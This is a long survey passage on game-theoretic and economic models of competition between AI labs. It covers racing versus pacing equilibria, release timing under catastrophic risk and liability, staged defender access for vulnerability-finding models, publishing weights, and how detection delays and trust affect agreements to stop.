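*Why AGI is not like climate change* suggests that the game stays a prisoner's dilemma only as long as both players believe they can race and win. In this example, one lab believing this is enough to prevent joint pacing from being an equilibrium, so evidence of danger helps most when it reaches the more optimistic lab. Raising the optimist's estimate of the danger from 0.1 to 0.35 makes joint pacing an equilibrium, but if the worried lab's estimate rises from 0.4 to 0.7 instead, the optimist still races.

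Both labs may race even if neither is an optimist. If both believe that d is 0.35, each should pace only if it is at least 68 percent sure that the other will. A lab that sees a one-in-three chance that its rival is an optimist can be at most 67 percent sure, so it races, and its rival may do the same for the same reason. The risk grows with the number of labs. If each of five labs independently has a 20 percent chance of being an optimist, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one is.

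### Which equilibrium the players reach

Showing that the game is a stag hunt therefore proves only that joint restraint would be stable. Whether the players get there depends on how sure each is of the other. A lab should pace if its confidence that the rival will pace is at least

(both race − pace alone) ÷ [(both race − pace alone) + (both pace − race alone)]

In the worked example, the confidence a lab needs in its rival's restraint before restraint becomes its own better choice is 93 percent at d = 0.31, 68 percent at 0.35, 44 percent at 0.40 and 11 percent at 0.50. Racing is risk-dominant until d reaches about 0.39, meaning that it is the better choice for a lab that gives its rival even odds of restraint. Restraint is already an equilibrium when d is just above 0.30, but hardly any lab would be confident enough in its rival to choose it.

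The AI Impacts essay contains an early example of this problem. In its "safety-or-suicide race", building AI costs 1 and has a 50 percent chance of destroying everything, which is worth 10 to each side. A lone builder that survives takes the other side's 10. A player's expected payoff is 0 if both abstain, −1 if it builds alone, −6 if both build and −10 if it abstains alone. This is a stag hunt, but even with a 50 percent risk of destroying everything, a player needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will abstain before it does the same.

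How bad it is to lose drops out of the post's formula, but it affects whether racing is risk-dominant. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt when the chance of doom reaches 10 percent. Racing stays risk-dominant up to 18 percent if losing is as bad as winning is good, and up to 25 percent if losing is three times as bad. Ash's worry about being beaten by a secret project is a good reason to think players may fail to coordinate in a stag hunt, but it is a poor argument that the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

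Theory can't predict with certainty which equilibrium people will choose. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) notes that a population playing a stag hunt may settle on mutual defection. At d = 0.4, a population whose members copy successful strategies moves toward pacing if more than 44 percent pace at the start, and toward racing otherwise. Experimenters call the range of beliefs that favors cooperation the basin of attraction of the stag choice. According to *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams* (2026), players modeled as reasoning step by step can reach the better equilibrium even when this basin covers somewhat less than half of the possible beliefs.

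Inspection can do more in *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026), where hunters prepare their equipment, look at each other's, and can call off the hunt and start again if they see a mismatch. Preparing for the stag then carries almost no risk, and the worse equilibrium doesn't survive small mistakes. But this depends on the veto, and all the original equilibria return if players can push their own plans through without penalty. Labs have no such veto, because a lab that discovers a rival's secret training run can start racing too but can't cancel the run.

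Sources also disagree about how much inspectors could see. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be hard to hide because it needs enormous data centers, though they accept that distributed training or more efficient algorithms could change this. The New Indian Express points out that a data center training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. Both can be right, because satellites can confirm that a data center exists but not what it is used for. An agreement not to build the largest data centers would be easier to check than a limit on how existing ones are used, which would probably require inspectors inside the labs.

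### What repeated play adds

In RAND's version over time, both countries collect interim returns until AGI arrives, which happens in each round with probability a. If each must fix its speed in advance, joint pacing is stable when

race alone − both pace < (1 − a) ÷ a × (interim return from joint pacing − interim return from racing alone)

The left side uses the payoffs on AGI's arrival. If a is 10 percent and d is 0.1, racing alone gains 1.6, and joint pacing is stable only if it earns at least 0.18 more per round than racing alone. For labs, racing alone probably earns more per round, because a faster lab has better products to sell before AGI arrives. At d = 0.4, where the one-shot game is a stag hunt, an extra 0.09 per round for a lone racer is enough to turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma.

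If players can react to each other, the threat to race for good once a rival does can hold them back even when racing dominates in a single round. Leaving interim returns aside, the threat works when

a < (both pace − both race) ÷ (race alone − both race)

The limit falls from 27 percent at d = 0.1 to 13 percent at d = 0.05, because joint racing is then nearly as good as joint pacing, so the punishment is mild.

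A round lasts as long as it takes to notice that a rival has sped up. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each month and detection takes three months, the chance that it arrives before detection is 27 percent, and the threat of retaliation barely works. If detection takes six months, the chance is 47 percent and the threat fails. Better monitoring can therefore sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma, where assurance alone would not.

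In a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) is less hopeful about repetition. He starts from a one-shot game between the United States and China whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Adding repeated play, and then the option of a preemptive strike, makes competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when he adds risks that accumulate and threaten both sides.

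Abraham and colleagues' version also assumes that once both countries are racing, their odds are even again, however long one of them raced in secret. A lasting lead would weaken the threat. If the secret racer kept its 80 percent chance of winning, it would expect 7.56 at d = 0.1 even after its rival responded, well above the 6 from pacing, so the threat of racing would not deter it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar objection in 2024, writing that arms control would be extremely unstable in a tight race because breaking out is too easy. At d = 0.4, however, the same secret racer would expect only 5.04, so it would do better by pacing even if it could keep its lead.

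## When to release an AI system: timing models, 2025 to 2026

A lab that has finished a system can release it now or keep testing it. In several models from 2025 and 2026, labs choose how long to wait when a rival may release first and an unsafe system could do serious harm.

### The option to wait

Economists value the freedom to postpone an irreversible decision as they would a financial option. Suppose a product costs $100 million to launch and will be worth either $200 million or $40 million, with equal chances. Launching today has an expected profit of $20 million. If the firm will learn the product's value within a year, it can wait and launch only in the good case, which raises the expected profit to $50 million, ignoring interest. Making the bad case worse lowers the expected profit from launching today but doesn't affect the expected profit from waiting.

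If there is more than a 60 percent chance that a rival takes the market during the year, waiting is worth less than $20 million and the firm should launch at once.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first posted in December 2025, the finance researcher David Tan examines whether a large enough catastrophe would make players wait after all. In his model, the first player to deploy AGI is the leader and the other is the follower. The system is safe with probability π, and a safe system is worth V to the leader. Deploying costs I, and a catastrophe costs each player D. If the winner takes everything, then

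leader's payoff = π·V − (1 − π)·D − I

follower's payoff = −(1 − π)·D

The expected loss from a catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better whenever π·V is greater than I, however large D is.

With π = 0.8, D = 200, I = 10 and V = 40, leading is worth 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and following is worth −40. Both players would rather lead, although each would get 0 if nobody deployed. If D doubles to 400, the payoffs fall to −58 and −80, and leading is still better by 22.

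When D is 200, leading beats following once V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deploying only once V exceeds 62.5. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D raises the upper end to 112.5 and leaves the lower end at 12.5, so a worse catastrophe widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss.

Tan infers that a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. That follows if players learn only that D is larger. If they learn that their systems are less safe, π falls, and the leader is less likely to collect the prize. A fall in π from 0.8 to 0.4 doubles the lower threshold from 12.5 to 25.

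### When the catastrophe stops canceling out

The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. In the example with V = 40, a player unsure of its rival should lead only if it thinks the chance of the rival deploying is above 45 percent. That threshold rises to 73 percent if D is 400 and to 95 percent if D is 2,000.

Tan responds that the stag-hunt case in the RAND paper by Abraham and colleagues describes players before a race, whereas in his game the race is already under way and acceleration is the default. This assumes something about the rival that the payoffs don't establish. The assumption is easier to defend if V is growing, because both players may then expect deployment to become profitable later, and each will want to deploy just before the other, as in the 1985 timing game. Tan's thresholds compare payoffs at a single moment, so they don't show how early the players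 would end up deploying.

The cancellation also requires that waiting does not reduce the risk. Suppose the rival is a year behind, and a further year of research would cut the rival's chance of causing a catastrophe from 20 to 12 percent. With D at 200, following is worth −24 and leading −18, so leading is still better. With D at 400, following is worth −48 and leading −58, so the leader waits. Tan accepts a version of this point, writing that the leader can go back to weighing costs and benefits if monitoring shows that a rival is far from ready. But near the end of the race, he expects monitoring to set off a sprint, because a laggard that sees the leader about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

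Finally, both players must believe that their systems are equally safe. If a player thinks its own system is 80 percent safe and its rival's 70 percent, it gains an extra 0.1 × D by leading, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium is 20 when D is 200 and 200 when D is 2,000, so the players most worried about catastrophe have the strongest reason to hurry. Both players can think their own system is safer, though at most one can be right. A player that thinks its rival's system is safer has a reason to wait, which also grows with D.

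Tan's result doesn't depend on D being the same for both players, though he lists that assumption as a limitation, because each player compares its own loss as leader with its own loss as follower. The result does depend on each player losing as much from a catastrophe its rival causes as from one it causes itself.

Private liability removes that equality. If the player that causes a catastrophe must also pay a penalty P, leading is better only when π·V exceeds I + (1 − π)·P. In the example, a penalty of 200 raises the threshold from 12.5 to 62.5. A penalty of 400, twice the loss to each player, raises it to 112.5, where the expected value of a safe system covers the expected losses of both players. Tan derives this "double liability rule" by counting only the two players, so the penalty would have to be larger if the catastrophe also harmed other people.

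Nobody could collect such a penalty after a global catastrophe. Tan therefore proposes that a lab post money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his formula, the leader pays the penalty only after a catastrophe, which happens 20 percent of the time, so a certain forfeit of 80 would deter as much as a penalty of 400. No lab could post even that much if D stands for the loss of everything, but any deposit raises the threshold somewhat. Tan's other remedy is to share the prize. In the example, the follower would have to receive 44 percent of it for the threshold to match the one under double liability.

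### Release as an experiment

In Tan's model a catastrophe is final. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) assumes instead that a firm can stop the harm from an unsafe system by withdrawing it after one period. Firms can then learn whether a system is safe by releasing it, and a firm may want its rival to release first so that it can learn from the result.

The model has two periods. A system is unsafe with probability λ. A safe system earns its owner $100 million a period if it is the only one on the market. An unsafe system causes a disaster as soon as the firm releases it, and the firm pays a liability, also $100 million. Both dollar amounts are illustrative. A firm that doesn't release in period 1 runs a beta test, which detects an unsafe system with probability β and never flags a safe one as unsafe.

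Suppose a firm has no rival and its system has a 55 percent chance of being unsafe. If the firm releases at once, it expects to lose $10 million in period 1 (45 − 55) and earn $45 million in period 2, when it sells only if the system has proved safe, for a total of $35 million. If it waits and its test catches 90 percent of unsafe systems, it expects $39.5 million (45 − 5.5). Waiting has the higher expected profit if the test catches more than about 82 percent of unsafe systems.

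With two firms, three more numbers matter:

- Firms that release in the same period split the market equally, and each pays half the liability if its system is unsafe.
- A firm that releases a safe system first keeps a share k of the market when the other arrives. In this example k is 80 percent.
- The correlation ρ measures how alike the two systems' risks are. At 0 they are independent, and at 1 the systems are either both safe or both unsafe. Choi and colleagues expect a high correlation, because developers build AI systems with similar methods.

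The table applies their payoff formulas to four cases. Payoffs are in millions of dollars per firm over both periods, which count equally.

| Chance unsafe | Correlation | Test catches | Both wait | Release alone | Wait alone | Both release | Equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 0.8 | 100% | 25.0 | 27.0 | 13.0 | 20.0 | both release |
| 55% | 0 | 100% | 34.9 | 31.0 | 28.8 | 29.9 | both wait, or both release |
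| 65% | 0.8 | 100% | 19.8 | −1.1 | 10.6 | 4.8 | both wait |
| 65% | 1 | 70% | 0.9 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 2.5 | both wait |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms release early. Choi and colleagues call this outcome a race to the bottom.

If the two risks are independent, the game becomes a stag hunt. The first mover's larger share is worth $30 million, but only if both systems are safe, since a firm whose rival has failed gets the whole market anyway. The chance that both are safe falls from 40 percent at a correlation of 0.8 to 20 percent when the risks are independent, which cuts the expected gain from going first from $12 million to $6 million. Releasing alone in period 1 has an expected cost of $10 million, which is more than the gain. Releasing alongside a rival costs only $5 million, because the firms split the loss, so a firm that expects its rival to release will release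 too. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by the fear of missing out.

This effect depends heavily on the rule that two firms split the liability. The rule is reasonable for harms that grow with the number of customers, such as bad medical advice, but less so for a single catastrophic accident, which might be just as bad with half as many users. If each firm in the top row had to pay the full $100 million, a firm facing a rival that released early would do $20 million better by waiting, and only one of the two would release in period 1.

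### Too early, too late, or neither

The bottom row of the table shows the opposite problem. The test misses 30 percent of unsafe systems, so the best way to learn is to release. But the two firms' systems are perfectly correlated, so each can learn everything from the other's release. Each firm therefore waits for the other to go first and gets $0.9 million, instead of the $2.5 million it would get if they released together.

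Choi and colleagues find three regimes as risk rises. For the 80 percent first-mover share and the liability used here, and assuming that firms settle on the better equilibrium when there are two, they are:

| Chance unsafe | Possible distortion, compared with what maximizes joint profit |
| --- | --- |
| 50% to 62% | both firms release too early |
| 62% to 73% | too little early release |
| above 73% | none, because waiting is best for each firm and for both together |

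Below 50 percent, early release is profitable from the first period, and both firms release at once whether or not they coordinate.

"Possible" means that the distortion occurs for some combinations of test quality and correlation. A pair of firms would not pass through all three regimes as its risk rose, because releasing too early requires a better test than releasing too little does. If the test is poor, early release may be the pair's best way to learn. With a better test, early release becomes wasteful, but competition can still push the firms into it. Better tests can therefore create a race to the bottom where there was none, even though they also make waiting more attractive.

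With a perfect test and a correlation of 0.8, each firm does best to release, whatever its rival does, when the chance of an unsafe system is between 50 and 56 percent. Between 56 and 60 percent there are two equilibria, and above 60 percent both firms wait. These thresholds are high only because the liability is so small. If an unsafe release cost a firm nine periods' profit, releasing would be the best choice between 10 and 13 percent, and there would be two equilibria between 13 and 15 percent. The ranges are narrow at either level of liability, so a regulator would need a precise estimate of the risk to know which one applied.

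"Too little early release" means too little by the standard of the firms' joint profit. Choi and colleagues show that society is best off when nobody releases early if a disaster would greatly harm outsiders and the two periods count about equally. In that case, free-riding on a rival's experiment protects the public. The regime also depends on reversibility, since a firm learns nothing useful from a release it can't undo.

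Their first policy is to set liability so that the firms' joint interest matches society's. If consumers gain C dollars for every dollar of profit, liability should equal the total harm divided by 1 + C. This is less than the full harm because the firm doesn't collect the full benefit either. Liability alone doesn't stop two firms from racing against their joint interest, so Choi and colleagues also favor weakening first-mover advantages and making systems less alike. They conclude that direct rules on deployment may be justified, because governments have few tools for doing either and fear of missing out can start a race even between firms with independent risks.

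In the preliminary preprint *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) predicts that rival labs' release dates will cluster, because both firms in the model release on the same early date. This seems to conflict with the model's equations, which determine that date by assuming that the second firm releases later.

### Giving defenders a head start

A lab can also release a system to some people before others. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) model this choice in *The Oracle's Gambit* for AI that finds software flaws, which helps both defenders, who fix the flaws, and attackers, who exploit them. The lab moves first and sets a window of W weeks in which only defenders have its new model. If W = 0, everyone gets it at once. The lab can also withhold it from everyone.

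A defender and an attacker then race over each flaw for 48 weeks. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker can find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backward from the patch once the defender ships it. Each step's weekly probability of success depends on the AI model in use, and the average wait in weeks is one divided by that probability.

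Adding up these average waits shows how the race changes from one model to the next. The table uses the probabilities Landolt and colleagues report and leaves out the attacker's route through a shipped patch.

| Defender's AI | Attacker's AI | Weeks until exploit is ready | Weeks until patch ships |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 39 | 35 |
| o4-mini | o4-mini | 23 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 | 15 |
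| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 13 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 7 | 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 10 |

When both sides move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the defender saves three weeks and the attacker saves almost five. Installing the patch still takes nine weeks, so the attacker has longer to do damage. If only the defender gets the new model, the patch ships before the exploit is ready.

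Their full solution shows the same pattern. As both sides advance from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks become more frequent, but the defender's losses barely change, from 13.8 to 13.2 in the game's units. Holding the attacker at Opus 4.6 cuts those losses to 9.5. Landolt and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap between the two sides matters more than the level they share. They attribute the attacker's edge to the defender's longer list of steps. But by their own probabilities, the defender shipped first with the two oldest models, so the edge also depends on recent models having improved faster at attack than at defense.

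For Mythos Preview, the lab's best window is 24 weeks when there are two flaws to fix and 12 weeks when there is one. The lab weighs the defender's losses against a penalty of 0.05 for each week of delay, so a 24-week window adds a penalty of 1.2 and reduces the defender's losses by about 3.5. Landolt and colleagues had no data for setting the penalty. They tried a range of values and picked one from the middle of the band in which the lab chooses a limited window, so the 24-week result partly reflects the value they picked.

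Landolt and colleagues estimated the weekly probabilities by adapting the Delphi method, a procedure for pooling expert estimates. They had GPT-5.1 play five security experts, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. They gave each persona benchmark results and the developers' own reports on their models, and had it estimate the weekly chance of success at each step. The average estimate for writing an exploit rose from 4 percent with GPT-4o to 26 percent with Mythos Preview.

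To test the result, the paper draws 150 sets of probabilities for each new model from the spread of the panel's answers. Early access for defenders was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of draws. But the panel's five experts were all GPT-5.1, given five different descriptions, so an error in the model's judgment could affect all of them without widening the spread. The panel also converted scores on whole tasks into weekly probabilities for single steps, and nobody has checked those probabilities against real patching or hacking.

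Landolt and colleagues compare their result with Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected partners Mythos Preview before its public release. Mozilla used it to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6. This is good evidence that defenders can use a head start, but it does little to show how long it should last. Their model also includes only one lab. If a rival releases an equally capable model in week 5, attackers catch up then, even if the first lab is still holding its model back, so a lab that expects this has less to gain from waiting.

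Early access also helps only if defenders use it. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank that searches its own software for flaws while an attacker looks for one way in. Early access gives the bank time, and the bank's liability for a breach determines how hard it works during that time. Full liability isn't always best, because an attacker that expects quick repairs hurries too, and the bank's extra spending can exceed the harm it prevents. Gans finds that when AI makes both sides better at searching, early access is worthwhile in more cases, but the best early-access period isn't necessarily longer.

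### Publishing the weights

The opposite of a restricted release is to publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so that anyone can run and modify it. Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel (2026), in *Why Open Source?*, ask when a team that wants to win the race would do this. A team's payoff is its own progress minus that of its best rival. Publishing helps the team, for example through outside bug fixes and easier recruitment, but its rivals can learn from the model too. The team therefore publishes if doing so raises its own progress more than its best rival's.

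Suppose teams A, B and C have progress scores of 100, 97 and 60. If C publishes, it gains 5, A gains 2 and B gains 4. C publishes because this narrows its gap to the leader, A, from 40 to 37. B's gain doesn't matter to C, because B is still behind A. If A publishes, it also gains 5, but B gains 12 by learning from the stronger model. A would go from 3 ahead of B to 4 behind, so it does not publish.

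Mladenovic and colleagues conclude that teams further behind have more reason to publish, provided the leaders learn little from a weaker team's model. They consider this condition reasonable but don't measure it. A laggard with an idea that the leader lacks might do better to keep it secret.

They also let teams publish part of their work, for example by releasing the weights but keeping other parts private. Suppose B would gain 10 from C's model instead of 4. Full publication would lift B to 107, and C would lose 2 overall. But if C opens up only three-eighths of the way, just enough for B to match A, C gains about 1 overall. Partial openness can thus be a team's best choice even when full openness would hurt it.

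Mladenovic and colleagues treat the gains in their model as free parameters and don't estimate them. They also leave revenue and misuse out of the payoff, so the model can explain why a laggard might publish but can't be used to judge whether it should. Choi and colleagues recommend public support for open models because cheap alternatives weaken the first mover's advantage. But they assume in their model that a firm can withdraw a system that proves unsafe, which is impossible once others have downloaded the weights.

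## Labs that share a catastrophe risk and watch each other, 2026

Three economics papers from 2026 model how hard and how far labs push development when a disaster at any one lab would ruin them all. In the release models, by contrast, a lab decides when to launch a system it has already built. The results of the three papers depend on how many labs there are, how quickly each notices that another has stopped, and whether a lab that has stopped can start again.

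### More firms, less safety

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in what they call doom, but delays its arrival. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the industry shifts some of them from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

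A simplified example that ignores arrival dates shows why. Suppose a safe win is worth 10 to the winner and doom means a loss of 40 for every firm. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all the resources that go into speed. The chance of doom is 0.1 + 0.3z, where z is the fraction of its resources that the winner put into speed. Let n equal firms all choose z, and let one of them consider moving a small extra fraction, ε, of its resources from safety to speed.

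1. Its chance of winning rises by ε(n − 1)/(n²z). If p is the chance of doom, winning instead of losing is worth 10(1 − p).
2. In the one case in n where it would have won anyway, its system is now more dangerous by 0.3ε. Doom instead of a safe win costs it 50, so the expected loss is 15ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

(1 − 1/n) × 10(1 − p) = 15z

Adding firms shrinks both the gain and the loss, but the loss shrinks faster because a firm in a crowded race will probably not be the one whose carelessness matters.

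| Firms | Resources going to speed | Chance of doom | Value of winning | Value of losing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 27% | 18% | 0.9 | −7.3 |
| 3 | 35% | 21% | −0.3 | −8.2 |
| 5 | 41% | 22% | −1.2 | −9.0 |
| 10 | 46% | 24% | −1.9 | −9.5 |

With three or more firms, even the winner can expect a net loss from reaching AGI. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size. Firms keep racing beyond it because losing the race is worse. If one of three firms dropped out, the other two would slow to the two-firm pace, but the firm that left would still expect a payoff of −7.3 from their race, compared with −5.6 if it stayed in. Dziuda similarly explains in a 2026 article by UChicago Harris, the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe hits a firm whether or not it takes part, so it may as well try to win.

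The critical size in this example depends on the 10 percent risk that safety spending cannot remove. Without that risk, winning would stay worthwhile no matter how many firms raced.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on doom changes sign at the critical size. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because firms put some of them into safety, but make it more dangerous when there are many. A cap on compute could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry. Jensen and colleagues also find that more expensive compute can help or hurt, but in their model the effect depends on how much harder it is to make stronger systems safe. Dziuda favors limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

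A binding commitment by one firm can also help both. If one of the two firms in the example could bind itself to putting 20 percent into speed instead of 27, its rival's best reply would fall to 24 percent. The committed firm's expected payoff would rise from −3.2 to −2.8, and its rival's from −3.2 to −2.1. This gives a self-interested firm a reason to ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

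*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) found that extra competitors make a race less reckless and that two is the worst number of competitors. In Polborn's model, each player chooses how far to loosen its restrictions, and disaster strikes everyone if any player passes an unknown threshold. He compares this risk to the 1942 fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere.

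The two results differ because the models make different assumptions about whether a firm must win for its recklessness to do harm. In the example above, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, so each added firm weakens the deterrent. In Polborn's model, the least restrained player sets the danger whether it wins or not. Loosening restrictions further than the others therefore carries its full risk however many players there are, but it improves a player's chance of winning by less as more join. If the prize is worth a tenth of the loss from a disaster, his condition implies that a third player lowers the pressure to loosen restrictions by about 10 percent, and that five players lower it by about a third. If the prize is worth more than that loss, a third player raises the pressure, so the finding is less general than he suggests.

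In Polborn's game, it is always an equilibrium for no player to restrain itself, because a player that tightens its restrictions alone falls behind and makes nobody safer. But in his main model the players choose simultaneously, so no player can show the others that it has stopped before they choose.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that watch each other. Each firm advances its technology at the same speed until it stops, and it can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. The hazard of disaster depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, which they call the frontier, and disaster can only happen while the frontier is advancing. This is equivalent to an unknown threshold like Polborn's, because technology that has reached a given level without disaster is safe to keep using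 at that level. If both firms stop, they keep earning profits with no further risk of disaster.

To find when a firm should stop, suppose the two firms are level and one considers continuing for a short time, dt, while its rival's technology stays fixed.

1. Going on raises all of the firm's future profits by a proportion G × dt, where G is the proportional gain in profit from more technology.
2. With probability λ × dt, a disaster happens in that time and wipes out all of those profits.
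3. The firm should therefore continue while G > λ and stop when G = λ. The discount rate drops out, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, firms share a market by the logit formula, with a contest sensitivity of 1. Technology is measured in years of development, and each year raises the value of a firm's market by 30 percent. When two firms are level, a small lead also raises the leader's market share at a rate of 50 percent per year of lead, so G is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year, grows by 40 percent a year and reaches 0.8 after 3.5 years. The 30 and 40 percent growth rates are compounded continuously.

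| Stopping point | Gain from going on (G) | Years | Chance of disaster by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| best for two firms that stay level | 0.30 | 1.0 | 22% |
| best for a firm whose rival never left the start | 0.43 | 1.9 | 44% |
| best for a level firm that expects its rival to stop now | 0.80 | 3.5 | 78% |

The last row is an upper bound on the frontier in every equilibrium, as long as each firm sees immediately when the other stops. At 3.5 years, even a firm left alone in the race would stop. Each firm therefore knows that if it stops, the race ends, so neither goes further. Before that point, each firm continues partly to gain market share that it never gets, because its rival is advancing too. Fudenberg and Koh describe this as the behavior of a firm that keeps wrongly believing its rival is about to stop.

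The middle row is a lower bound, because the last firm to stop has at least as much reason to continue as a firm without a serious rival. The two firms can't plan to stop together before the upper limit of 3.5 years, because either would gain by continuing alone. They therefore either stop at different dates or both continue to that limit. With these numbers, both continue to 3.5 years even if one firm has the role of stopping first.

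A more dangerous technology shortens this race enough to make it safer overall. If the hazard is twice as high at every stage, the upper limit on the race's length falls to 1.7 years, and the chance of disaster by then falls from 78 to 63 percent. Greater danger gives a firm more reason to stop because it can make its rival stop by stopping first. In Tan's release model, a worse catastrophe gave no reason to wait when the rival was certain to deploy.

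### When a stop takes time to notice

If news of a stop reaches the rival after a random delay, the firm that stopped loses business in the meantime to a rival that is still improving, and the danger continues. When the delay is long enough, stopping first isn't worth it, and there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster.

For this case, Fudenberg and Koh use a simpler example in which both firms should stop at once. With time measured in years, the hazard is 1 a year and the discount rate is 10 percent. Each year of development adds 50 percent to a firm's own profit and takes 25 percent from its rival's. In multiples of current annual profit, each firm gets 10 if both stop now and 1.2 if both keep racing. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets 0.7.

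Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay is more than 15 years. The limit is this long because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing, so even a small chance that the rival will notice in time justifies stopping. At a hazard of 0.6 a year, the limit is 7 years. With numbers like these, slow detection alone is not much of an obstacle to stopping when each firm knows the other is rational.

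Shorter detection delays still cause some overshoot. Each firm would prefer the other to stop first, so both wait, as in a war of attrition. But the firm that outlasts its rival gains only what it can earn before it notices that the rival has stopped. When detection is fast, that gain is small, and the expected overshoot is roughly proportional to the delay.

### Three zones of trust

Doubt about the rival does far more damage. Fudenberg and Koh add a chance that the other firm never stops. They call such a firm "crazy", though a lab that doesn't believe in the danger would behave the same way. Trust is each firm's belief that its rival is rational. The table applies their formulas to the same example.

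| Average delay in noticing a stop | Every equilibrium races to disaster | Stopping together and racing are both equilibria | Two rational firms probably stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 years | trust below 7% | 7% to 30% | above 30% |
| 2 years | below 9% | 9% to 17% | above 17% |
| 15 months | below 11% | 11% to 13% | above 13% |
| 6 months | below 8% | none | above 8% |

As detection gets faster, the left-hand and right-hand zones both grow until the middle one disappears. Better monitoring can therefore make things worse before it improves them. Suppose firms whose trust is 8.3 percent have agreed to stop today. Each firm can stop as agreed or keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped.

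- If the rival never stops, a firm that waits for proof gets 1.2 instead of 0.7. At 92 percent odds, this is worth 0.40.
- If the rival does stop, waiting exposes both firms to the hazard until the news arrives. With a four-year delay, this costs 5.9 of the 10 that stopping together would bring, or 0.49 at 8 percent odds. Waiting isn't worth it, and the agreement can hold.
- With a two-year delay, waiting costs 4.5, or 0.38 on average. Now each firm prefers to wait for proof, so the agreement collapses and every equilibrium ends in disaster.
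- With a six-month delay, waiting is cheaper still, but stopping first has become attractive. A rational rival will soon notice and follow, which raises the firm's payoff from 1.2 to 6.3. At 8 percent odds this is worth 0.42, slightly more than the 0.40 that the firm risks.

Faster news thus undermines agreements to stop together, and it helps a firm that is willing to go first.

These levels of trust are low only because the example's hazard is enormous. At a hazard of 0.6 a year and a two-year delay, the labs race to disaster in every equilibrium if trust is below 38 percent. When the danger is milder, labs need much more trust to avoid racing, because they gain less from stopping.

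High trust doesn't make the world safe either. With a two-year delay and trust of 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms both race forever is at most 4.4 percent. But at that level of trust, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one firm is the type that never stops, and in this model one such firm makes disaster certain.

### Labs that can pause and resume

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is a risk of catastrophe only while the frontier is above the threshold. This risk may grow with the gap between them, and it continues during a pause until the threshold catches up.

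Profits have the same form as in the detection example. Each year of full-speed development raises a firm's own profit by 40 percent (α = 0.4) and lowers its rival's by 30 percent (β = 0.3). The discount rate is 15 percent, and safety advances at half of full speed (g = 0.5). The hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, to keep the arithmetic simple. The two firms start level, exactly at the threshold.

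If both pace along the threshold, profits grow by g(α − β), or 5 percent a year, with no danger. In multiples of current annual profit, each firm gets

both pace = 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.05) = 10

If both race, profits grow by α − β, or 10 percent a year, but the hazard cuts them short:

both race = 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10 + λ)

This equals 10 when λ is 5 percent a year and is lower when λ is higher. In general, joint pacing pays at least as much as joint racing if

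λ_eff ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

The right side is the growth that both firms give up by slowing down together. The left side is the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would give racing the same value as the actual hazard does. For example, if the hazard starts at zero and rises by 5 percentage points for each year of racing, the effective hazard is 16 percent.

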